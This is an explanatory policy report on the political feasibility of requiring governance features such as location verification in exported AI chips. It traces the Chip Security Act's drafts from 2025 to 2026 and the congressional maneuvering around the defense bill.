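# Political feasibility of mandating governance features in AI chips

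## What would a mandate require, and who could impose one?

An AI chip is a processor made for training or running large AI models. Data centers buy most of them, and exporting the most advanced ones from the United States to certain countries requires government permission. Some US lawmakers and researchers want these chips to have governance features, which help someone other than the owner check or enforce a rule about a chip's location or use. These features can be in the hardware, the firmware (low-level software stored on the device) or other software. A mandate would legally require such a feature or an accepted substitute. The leading proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of detecting diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it. The bill was not law as of December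 5, 2026.

### Export controls and licenses

The current restrictions date from October 2022, when the Biden administration began limiting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The aim was to limit military and surveillance uses by adversaries, above all China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which define controlled goods by technical category rather than brand. Category 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The rules target a small share of chip production. High-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,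 2025).

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular sale abroad. The application names the quantity and the end user, and BIS can approve it, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The license requirement applies to exports, not domestic purchases, so Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy the same chips there, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security institute BISI.

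US control over AI chips weakens after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that foreign resellers remain liable under US rules, but that Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not liable for a reseller's actions unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described how smugglers usually exploit this gap: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. As of September 2026, restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases, Southeast Asian ports and other channels, according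 to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Most of the paperwork comes before shipment, and governance features are mainly an attempt to check what happens afterwards.

### The range of features

Proposals differ in how much an outsider would learn about a chip, and in whether the outsider could also stop it from working.

Location verification would require the least. It means checking that a chip is in the country or at the site its owner has declared, and it can be done without using the chip's electronics. An inspector can read serial numbers on site or direct a live video tour. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a scheme in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy. The electronic version measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Researchers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's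 H100, and Nvidia has worked on its own version. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring a data center's chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate location from communication times with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips.

That software is now available as Fleet Intelligence, which is free and optional. In the post announcing its general release, Nvidia described inventory, health alerts and integrity checks but did not mention locating chips by reply time. The integrity checks are a form of tamper reporting, the next step up in intrusiveness. The chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin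 chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Protecting against someone who opens the package and alters the circuits is harder, and O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical attack among the open research questions.

Usage reporting would give outsiders information about the work a chip does. In the simplest design, meters on the chip would count operations and the chip would sign the totals, so that a regulator could check whether a training run had passed a legal threshold. A 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. More ambitious designs would distinguish AI training from other computing, or verify facts about a model's training data without exposing the data. Fleet Intelligence already collects readings on how busy chips are, but for the operator's benefit. Signed reports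 that a regulator could trust across thousands of linked chips, even when the owner wants to cheat, are still only a proposal.

Under license-dependent operation, a chip stops working unless it holds a valid digital license, which is a cryptographic key loaded onto the chip and is separate from an export license. The key would expire after a set amount of computation, and the owner would then have to request a new one. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought on-chip controls of this general kind to policymakers' attention. Knight (2024) pointed out in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that a regulator could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew a license. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that a firmware update could bring a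 minimal version to existing chips within about a year, if they already have certain common security features, though it would not withstand physical attacks. A related idea would cap the number of chips that can connect to one another, so that a buyer could run small jobs but not assemble a training cluster. Both ideas are designs rather than products.

The furthest-reaching feature is remote shut-off, which critics call a "kill switch". An outside party could disable a chip that was running normally, or the chip could disable itself on detecting that it was in a forbidden country. Nvidia says that its chips have no kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea, Transformer reported. The same timing check can feed a report to a regulator or trigger a shutdown. This matters politically because a foreign buyer may not believe that the check will only ever be used for reporting.

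### How timing-based location verification works

The method needs a server, usually called a landmark, in a known, trusted place. The landmark sends the chip a challenge over the internet and records how long the chip takes to answer. The chip signs its answer with a secret key unique to that chip, so another machine cannot answer in its place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a fast answer limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

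Suppose the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and return, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each leg. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most

5 × 300 = 1,500 km

away. Most internet traffic runs through optical fiber, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond. On that assumption the limit is

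5 × 200 = 1,000 km.

If the landmark is in Singapore and the owner declares a data center in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, the reading fits the declaration. It also rules out China, because the island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore and even a perfect signal would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip.

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion and indirect routes also delay traffic. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the example of a packet that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm and Munich, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur replies late, it might be in Shenzhen, or the network might just have been busy.

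Both speeds have drawbacks. If the regulator assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, a smuggler with a faster radio or satellite link might make a chip appear closer than it is. If the regulator assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, no signal can travel faster, but the landmark must receive a reply in under 6.7 milliseconds instead of 10 to show that a chip is within 1,000 km. From tests with real network timings, IAPS judged that chips within the required distance would often fail this stricter check, perhaps more than half the time. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the measurement itself.

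Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing, but its signals are weak inside data centers, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Timing gives a position to within 10 to 1,000 km. That is usually enough to identify the country, but less often near a border. Gdańsk in Poland, for example, is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

The check also works only on chips that are installed, switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot locate chips in a shipping container or a warehouse. Much diversion happens in transit. A missing response is also hard to interpret, because CSIS notes that some data centers deliberately stay off the internet and that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rarely run all their chips at once. Even a correct location does not identify the user. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore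 might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor who rents it from abroad.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the alternatives and rated timing checks backed by physical inspections as the most robust and feasible option. It also argued that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention, and it projected only modest benefits in the form of leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers.

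### Four routes to a mandate

Each legal route has its own veto points, the people or bodies whose refusal can stop a measure.

BIS could act by regulation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president, and through the president the Commerce Department, broad power over exports of civilian goods with military uses. A BIS rule could allow certain chips to be exported only if they carry a given feature. It would not cover chips sold and used in the United States, although a company might find it simpler to build one version for everyone. Congress exempted rules under the act from the usual public-comment procedure and from the ordinary way of challenging agency decisions in court, which makes this the fastest route. BIS used this power as recently as November 2026, when it issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in the chip controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to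 close AI chip loophole*, 2026). The veto points are all inside the executive branch: the leadership of BIS, the secretary of commerce, the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which take part in export-control decisions, and the White House, where the president's opposition would be enough to stop a rule.

BIS could also write the requirement into individual licenses, which Avellar and Grunewald treat as one of the ordinary ways to get an exporter to carry out checks. A loose precedent is the requirement that foreign data centers BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS can impose a license condition without a general rule and aim it at the riskiest buyers. The same departments can block the condition, and an exporter or customer who dislikes the terms can avoid it by abandoning the sale. It also applies only to sales that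 need a license, and the administration decides which sales those are.

A stand-alone statute would bind the administration, but many more people can stop it. Export controls fall to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate, and either chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote. Party leaders control floor time, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a determined opponent. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and if the president vetoes it, supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override. The Chip Security Act cleared one of these hurdles in March 2026, when the House committee approved it unanimously.

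The last route is to attach the text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so legislators often add unrelated measures to it. The Export Control Reform Act became law that way. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for the coming year (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A small group of negotiators then settles the final text, usually with the consent of the committee chairs who have jurisdiction over an added measure. The measure therefore needs a few private approvals instead of a series of public votes, and a single refusal can block it. On December 3, 2026 the Senate Banking chair, Tim Scott, signaled support for a group of chip export bills for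 the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, quoting Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, described Scott as the final lawmaker whose approval was needed. The president can still veto the measure, but only by rejecting the whole defense bill. Donald Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

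### Three tests of feasibility

Both statutory routes depend on the Commerce Department. The House committee text of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the secretary up to a year to impose the requirement and leaves the choice of technique open. A vote in Congress therefore settles only part of the matter, so political feasibility is better treated as three separate tests.

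A mandate can be enacted by a statute or by a BIS rule or condition. To come into force, it also needs a written standard, chips or inspections that meet that standard, and someone who acts on the results. A long delay between enactment and coming into force is not necessarily a sign of failure. CSET advises regulators to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, and to consider a uniform requirement only after a period of testing. But an agency that is short of staff, or under instructions not to upset a trade negotiation, could let the delay continue indefinitely.

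A mandate also has to survive later pressure from companies, foreign governments or a new administration, and one imposed by executive action is more vulnerable than one imposed by statute. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration reversed its own restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and it didn't need a vote in Congress. An administration could drop a requirement that exists only in a BIS rule the same way. Only Congress can repeal a statute, although waivers and lax enforcement can leave it with little effect without any change to its text.

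## How did the Chip Security Act change as it advanced?

The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a requirement that every exported AI chip carry location verification within 180 days. The most recent public version, from June 2026, gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it accept on-site audits or a company's written assurance instead of a function in the chip. The wording may change again. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote on December 4, 2026, that the final text of the defense bill might appear within days.

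### The boot lock and the May 2025 bills

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes an early plan from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Commerce would have had six months to write rules for location verification and for a boot lock, which would stop a chip from starting up if it was not properly licensed under export controls. Foster said the technology for tracking chips was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts told Reuters the same. He conceded that the boot lock would be technically harder and wanted to start asking chip companies how they would build one.

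Neither version of the bill included the boot lock. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 1705, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 8. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 15, and Foster cosponsored it. The two texts are nearly identical, except that the Senate bill has Commerce coordinate its later studies with the secretary of defense. Both would have given Commerce 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export.

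From the start, the bills defined "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical safeguard. The requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a mechanism before export did more to tie the duty to the chip itself, because an auditor's later visit would be hard to count as something the chip was outfitted with.

The House bill kept something close to Foster's idea as a subject for study. It gave Commerce a year to assess further mechanisms, including "workload verification", which checks what kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. If Commerce judged any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within another two years. A form of remote shut-off could therefore have become compulsory about three years after enactment without another vote in Congress.

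### The 2025 redrafts

Most of the softening happened in a draft dated July 15, 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). "ANS" is short for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces a bill's entire text. The deadline moved from 180 days to one year, and "outfitted with" became "secured by". The definition of a mechanism now came with examples:

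- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips
- timing checks against a landmark server
- other methods that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

An audit can "secure" a chip from outside, so from this point a company could comply without adding anything to its product.

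The draft also added limits on how Commerce could read the bill. Nothing in it would direct the department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which ties a chip's operation to an approved area. Nor would it direct Commerce to weaken a chip's cybersecurity or to mandate hardware-based location verification. The clauses don't prohibit these measures, and they leave Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act unchanged. The June 2026 version states explicitly that those powers are unaffected.

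The bill also gained a waiver in July. Commerce could first issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If foreign chips outside the requirement were still numerous enough to undermine the bill's goals, Commerce could then waive the requirement after giving Congress seven days' notice.

Huizenga's August 29 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), adapted the redraft for that year's defense bill. It now required only a mechanism that "permits location verification". It also dropped workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of study topics, although Commerce could still examine any other method it thought appropriate. The text was plainly unfinished, since a drafter had left in a bracketed question about which record the bill meant,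 and Commerce's report on further mechanisms was due a year before the deadline for the study it was supposed to describe. Commerce still had to require any improvements that the study identified.

### The 2026 texts

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute on March 26, 2026, which it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In the passages that Rehman quotes, the substitute required Commerce to mandate, "to the maximum extent practicable", a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". The mechanism no longer had to verify the chip's location as such.

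Under the May 2025 bills, an exporter who learned that a chip licensed for Malaysia was in Thailand, or had passed to a different user within Malaysia, would have had to report it. The 2026 wording focuses instead on countries of concern, which the June version defines as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any others Commerce adds.

The March text was tougher than the 2025 versions in one respect. Those versions required a report only when a license holder obtained "credible information" that something was wrong, so a company that never looked might have had nothing to report. The March text would have required Commerce to demand a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a country of concern and a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism had passed.

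That duty became optional three months later. Huizenga's amendment to the next defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) provides that the final rule "may include" such a reporting requirement. It also drops the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the amendment, Commerce must impose the main requirement only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that Commerce itself writes. By mid-July, there was a move to put three China-focused export-control measures into the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

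Under the June text, Commerce would send Congress its recommendations within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill in the second half of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027.

The table compares the first bills with the August 2025 and June 2026 amendments. The suffix ".z" in the export-control codes marks products that BIS lists for another reason, such as encryption, but that also meet the AI chip thresholds.

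| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 amendment | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z and similar successors | Same codes; Commerce may limit them to products marketed for AI data centers | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z codes and equivalents, if designed or marketed for data centers |
| Chip security mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical safeguard, but it must implement location verification | Audits, company certifications, timing checks or other methods that permit location verification | Audits, company attestations, timing checks or other methods that can show a chip has not gone to a country of concern |
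| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 days |
| Reporting duty | License holders must report credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Same, but starting within 1 year | Commerce may require reports when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion to a country of concern |
| Further mechanisms | Study within 1 year, including workload verification and changes to smuggled chips; Commerce must require what it finds appropriate | Study within 2 years, without those two topics; Commerce must require any improvements it identifies | Study within 2 years, then yearly for 3 years; Commerce may require improvements |
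| Limits on shut-off | None | No direction to require a kill switch, geofencing or hardware-based location verification | No direction to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical hardware changes for location verification |
| Privacy | Commerce must prioritize confidentiality in later requirements | Adds cybersecurity risk | Same, plus flexibility where local privacy or data laws require it |
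| Waiver | None | After a foreign direct product rule proves inadequate, with 7 days' notice | After findings on competitiveness, national security and existing powers, with 30 days' notice |

Some of the later changes tightened the text. The 2025 drafts would have let Commerce exclude products not "marketed" for AI data centers, which might have tempted companies to relabel chips. Under the June version, design counts as well as marketing, but central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic are excluded. The waiver is also harder to use than in 2025. Commerce must find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export-control powers have not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips. It must then give Congress a quantitative justification.

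The June version also moves up Commerce's advice to Congress on whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries under looser controls. The first bills allowed up to two years for this advice, while the June version calls for any such recommendations in the first report. The prospect of earlier loosening could give chip companies a commercial reason to want a credible mechanism, though Commerce need not recommend any.

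### Does the latest text require anyone to build in a feature?

The June amendment obliges Commerce to require some mechanism, but audits qualify, as do attestations from a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. A US company making an attestation must be able to show continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. If Commerce chose only these methods, manufacturers could keep selling the same chips unchanged.

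Commerce could also choose timing checks, which would require someone to supply the software or firmware. The text leaves the "categories of persons" under the duty to the rulemaking, but it exempts companies that only fabricate chips and do not design them. The work would therefore probably fall to a designer such as Nvidia rather than its manufacturer, TSMC. The first requirement can rely only on techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and the text does not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware for location verification. The 2025 drafts had ruled out directing any "hardware-based" mechanism. The newer wording more clearly leaves room for firmware that uses security hardware already in the chip.

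The provision on later improvements still uses the word "incorporate." Commerce "may" require chips to incorporate these improvements within two years of completing a study, or may have additional safeguards put in place some other way. Because the department doesn't have to act, the time limit puts little pressure on it.

Some descriptions of the bill do not reflect these changes. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged House members to support the bill the day before the committee met, said it would require chip manufacturers to "implement technical security measures". That fits the bill as introduced better than the text the committee approved. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a law that would make Commerce demand more of chipmakers, which is closer, though the text would also let Commerce put the burden on data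 center owners. After the vote, Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, spoke more modestly of "scaling up best security practices and encouraging innovative technologies" in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The June text would still create a mandate, because exporting a covered chip without an accepted safeguard would be illegal once the rule was in force, but the safeguard would not have to be a governance feature.

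### A workable law or an empty one?

The June amendment lets Commerce vary the verification method by region and by company. For example, Commerce could accept an attestation from an American cloud company running its own building in Ireland, and ask a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia for timing checks and inspections. The argument for this flexibility is that timing checks have limits, especially for offline data centers and sites near borders, so a law that required them everywhere would have had to make exceptions or keep some legitimate customers from buying chips.

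Letting Commerce choose among methods also answers part of the security objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the required mechanisms could give attackers a new way in and that location verification would be unreliable at scale. Audits add no code to a chip, and Commerce could use them wherever it judged a firmware method too risky. The amendment also requires Commerce to consult security specialists before it decides. But its protection for cybersecurity is slightly weaker than the 2025 wording, because it excludes only mechanisms that would "meaningfully" undermine a chip's security.

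The argument against relying on audits is that, unlike location verification, they don't show which chips to investigate. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Timing checks would separate a large group that had very likely not been smuggled from a smaller group worth a closer look. With audits alone, someone has to decide where to send the auditors without that information. Suppose a shell company in Malaysia receives a shipment in January and sends it to China in February. An annual audit would not find the chips missing until December. A daily timing check would show in the first weeks that the chips were not responding, or had never been switched on where they were supposed to be. A new shell company should not qualify to vouch for itself, so Commerce's choice between audits and timing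 checks matters most for the buyers most likely to smuggle.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objected in November 2026 that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can remove incriminating equipment first, and nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits for that reason. This is a sound criticism of the minimum that the text would allow, but Commerce could require surprise visits in the regulations, since nothing in the text rules them out. Avellar and Grunewald's random embassy checks would probably qualify under the catch-all for other methods. The requirement that verification be "reliable" also weighs against predictable audits.

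Rehman's other main complaint was that the deadlines had grown longer. The first requirement could take a year instead of 180 days. Improved mechanisms could take four years instead of the original three, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to act. Rehman acknowledged that these are maximums and urged readers to press Commerce to move faster. The extra six months for the first requirement seem defensible, because even with a full year, Commerce would have only 60 days between its report and a proposed rule, then about three months to consider comments and finish. For the improved mechanisms, the change from "shall" to "may" is more damaging than the extra year, because Commerce could study them indefinitely and never require one. Rehman also wanted a mandatory record of every exported chip's location and user, but that record has been optional since the first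 bills.

Rehman assumed that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, had lengthened the deadlines, but gave no evidence. The June text does require Commerce to consult companies and incorporate stakeholder feedback. Commerce's later studies must also address industry's comments on how the mechanisms are working.

Forcing the Commerce Department to act would also be hard. The amendment applies the Export Control Reform Act's exemptions from ordinary administrative law to the new requirement, so outside groups would probably have little chance in court if the department missed its deadline or settled for weak audits. Congress could hold hearings, withhold money or pass another law. Unless it did, the requirement's strength would depend largely on what the department recommended in its own report.

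## Who in Congress backs a mandate, and how did it reach the defense bill?

The Commerce Department will have these choices only if Congress passes the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers in both parties support the act, and few have voted against it or the measures grouped with it. By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it and two other export-control bills into the annual defense bill, which Congress had not passed as of December 7. A year earlier, the Senate had attached a different chip measure to the defense bill, but the version the president signed did not include that measure.

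### The Republican supporters

Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, presents the Chip Security Act as a help to the administration. In *UNANIMOUS*, a release from his office after the March committee vote, he said the bill supported the recommendations in President Trump's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, assumed that exports would continue. He said, "If we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that the Chinese military won't end up with them.

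John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, talked more about theft. He said in the same release that the act would make American chips harder to steal, protect American jobs and deny computing power to adversaries. He also said it would put location verification into effect, although the committee's text no longer required that as such.

Cotton leads the Chip Security Act in the Senate and is also an original cosponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. These positions are consistent because the Chip Security Act is compatible with selling more American chips abroad, while the Overwatch Act would separately determine which chips China can buy. Cotton has also shown some willingness to cross the White House. On December 3, Political Wire reported that he would pursue an investigation of Nvidia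 even if it implicated Trump.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the Overwatch Act and cares most about stopping sales. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he promised to "reinforce President Trump's policy" by writing the administration's existing restrictions into law. That wording lets a Republican limit a Republican president's choices without criticizing them. If the restrictions were in a statute, the administration could no longer lift them on its own, as it did for the H20 chip in 2025. Banks has been much harsher toward Nvidia. In PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), an interview after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on December 3, Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings.

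### The Democratic supporters

Among Democrats, Foster has asked for the most controls built into the chip. The bill he cosponsored left out the boot lock, but it could still lead to the location checks he wanted if Commerce chose them over audits.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, formerly the senior Democrat on the select committee on China, has worked on these issues mostly with Moolenaar. In 2025 the two proposed a House version of a bill to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. They later cosponsored a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling.

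Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backs all three measures that leaders have agreed to put into the defense bill. Faisal reported that she summed up the chip security part as a rule that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so the government can tell which country it goes to. The June 2026 text is weaker than that, because Commerce could accept audits instead.

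In July, Warren also used a statutory power to demand information about what the Senate Banking Committee's release *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) called the administration's failure to enforce AI chip controls on China. On September 23, she held a news conference with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Andy Kim of New Jersey about Trump's meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Democrats were pressing the president over his dealings with Xi amid a debate about AI export controls.

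Huizenga presents the bill as a way to carry out Trump's policy, while Warren supports it partly because she distrusts how Trump's officials enforce the existing rules. The bill can satisfy both because it orders Commerce to act and leaves most of the details to the department. That helps explain the broad support, but it postpones a disagreement. If Commerce relied mainly on company assurances, Huizenga could call that a best practice, and Warren would probably call it another failure to enforce.

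### Members who doubted or delayed

Few members of Congress have objected on record to a chip security mandate. Most of the delay came from people who control the schedule or from disputes about other subjects.

The clearest case is Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. That position let him hold up the measures without voting against them, and he did not signal support until December 3. By then, according to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

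Scott soon asked for more than the June text would require. In a Fox News interview on December 7, he proposed putting tracking equipment on advanced chips to help identify where they are used and by which companies, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). The June text would make a record of users optional. Scott also called for tighter oversight of access to chips in Southeast Asia.

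House leaders were another possible obstacle. In August 2026, three conservative groups sent a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep the chip bills in the final defense package. Semafor, which first reported the letter, said the White House opposed the bills. The groups evidently weren't sure of the two leaders' support, though the letter doesn't prove that either leader opposed the bills. Senate Democrats also delayed the defense bill in July over objections unrelated to chips.

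### How the 2025 attempt failed

The GAIN AI Act, the chip measure that got furthest in 2025, required no governance feature. The bill, which Banks sponsored, would have made American chip companies serve US customers before selling AI chips to China. Supporters argued that sales to Chinese companies disadvantaged American companies that needed the same chips. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate attached the measure to that year's defense bill in October.

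The House version had nothing similar. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had offered a proposal, but it never got a floor vote, according to Mondaq. Under the rule in *House Report 119-255* (2025), members could offer only amendments to the defense bill that were on an approved list. The GAIN AI Act therefore went into the final negotiations with the Senate's support but no House vote, so negotiators could leave it out without overriding anything the House had passed.

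Lawmakers left the provision out of the defense bill. The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) reports that the White House had opposed it after protests from Nvidia. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Banks's figure doesn't show how much Nvidia's lobbying contributed compared with the White House's opposition. Their effects are hard to separate because both opposed the provision.

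Huizenga's August 2025 amendment, which would have added the Chip Security Act to the same defense bill, did not become law either. Whether it failed to make the House's approved list or was dropped later, its sponsors had to start the next year with a committee vote. The amendment also had less support than the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had approved.

Opponents did not need to win a public vote against the measure in either case, and by the end its supporters could object only by rejecting the whole defense bill.

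### Committee votes in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42–2 on January 21, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank and one of the senders of the August letter. In March, Khawam wrote in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) that the Trump administration had upended a long-standing bipartisan consensus on restricting China's access to the best AI chips. The committee votes suggest that much of that consensus had survived in Congress.

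The Chip Security Act followed on March 26. Huizenga's office gave the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted. Both may be right, since a House committee can hold a voice vote and then a recorded one. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro in a chip-smuggling case, and Huizenga's office cited those charges as a reason to act.

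A unanimous committee vote shows that no member wanted to be recorded against the bill, but not how hard any of them would fight for it. In their August letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, the three conservative groups still cited committee approval as the main evidence of House support for all three measures. Five months after the 42–0 vote, the full House had not voted on the Chip Security Act.

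On April 22 the committee approved another slate of export-control bills, as well as the House version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that the White House and industry would object to the slate. Industry had already raised concerns about limits on shipments of chipmaking tools.

That act would rely on whistleblowers, rather than features built into chips, to catch smuggling. According to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), BIS would have to run a secure website for tips and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. People whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Employers could not fire or harass a worker for reporting a suspected violation.

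Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the Senate version, which passed without objection on May 20 and then needed House approval. A stand-alone chip enforcement bill could therefore clear the full Senate quickly, although this one required much less of industry than a mandate would. It would not make any company change a product, inspect a foreign data center or turn down a customer. It would mainly help BIS when an insider knows about the smuggling and is willing to talk. A location check could flag missing chips even if everyone involved kept quiet, but someone would have to install and maintain it.

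### What the House put in its defense bill

In late June, Huizenga and Mast tried to attach chip measures to the House defense bill through amendments submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026). Huizenga's amendment contained the chip security requirement. Mast's would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to require a license for exporting advanced chips to countries of concern.

The Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the House floor, allowed more than 300 amendments to the defense bill and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. Neither chip amendment appears in the list that the House Republican Cloakroom published for *H.R. 8800*, the House defense bill. The listed amendments from Huizenga and Mast cover other subjects, such as missile technology for Australia and Britain and payments for unused military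 leave. The list skips one number, but none of its entries contains any of the three chip measures.

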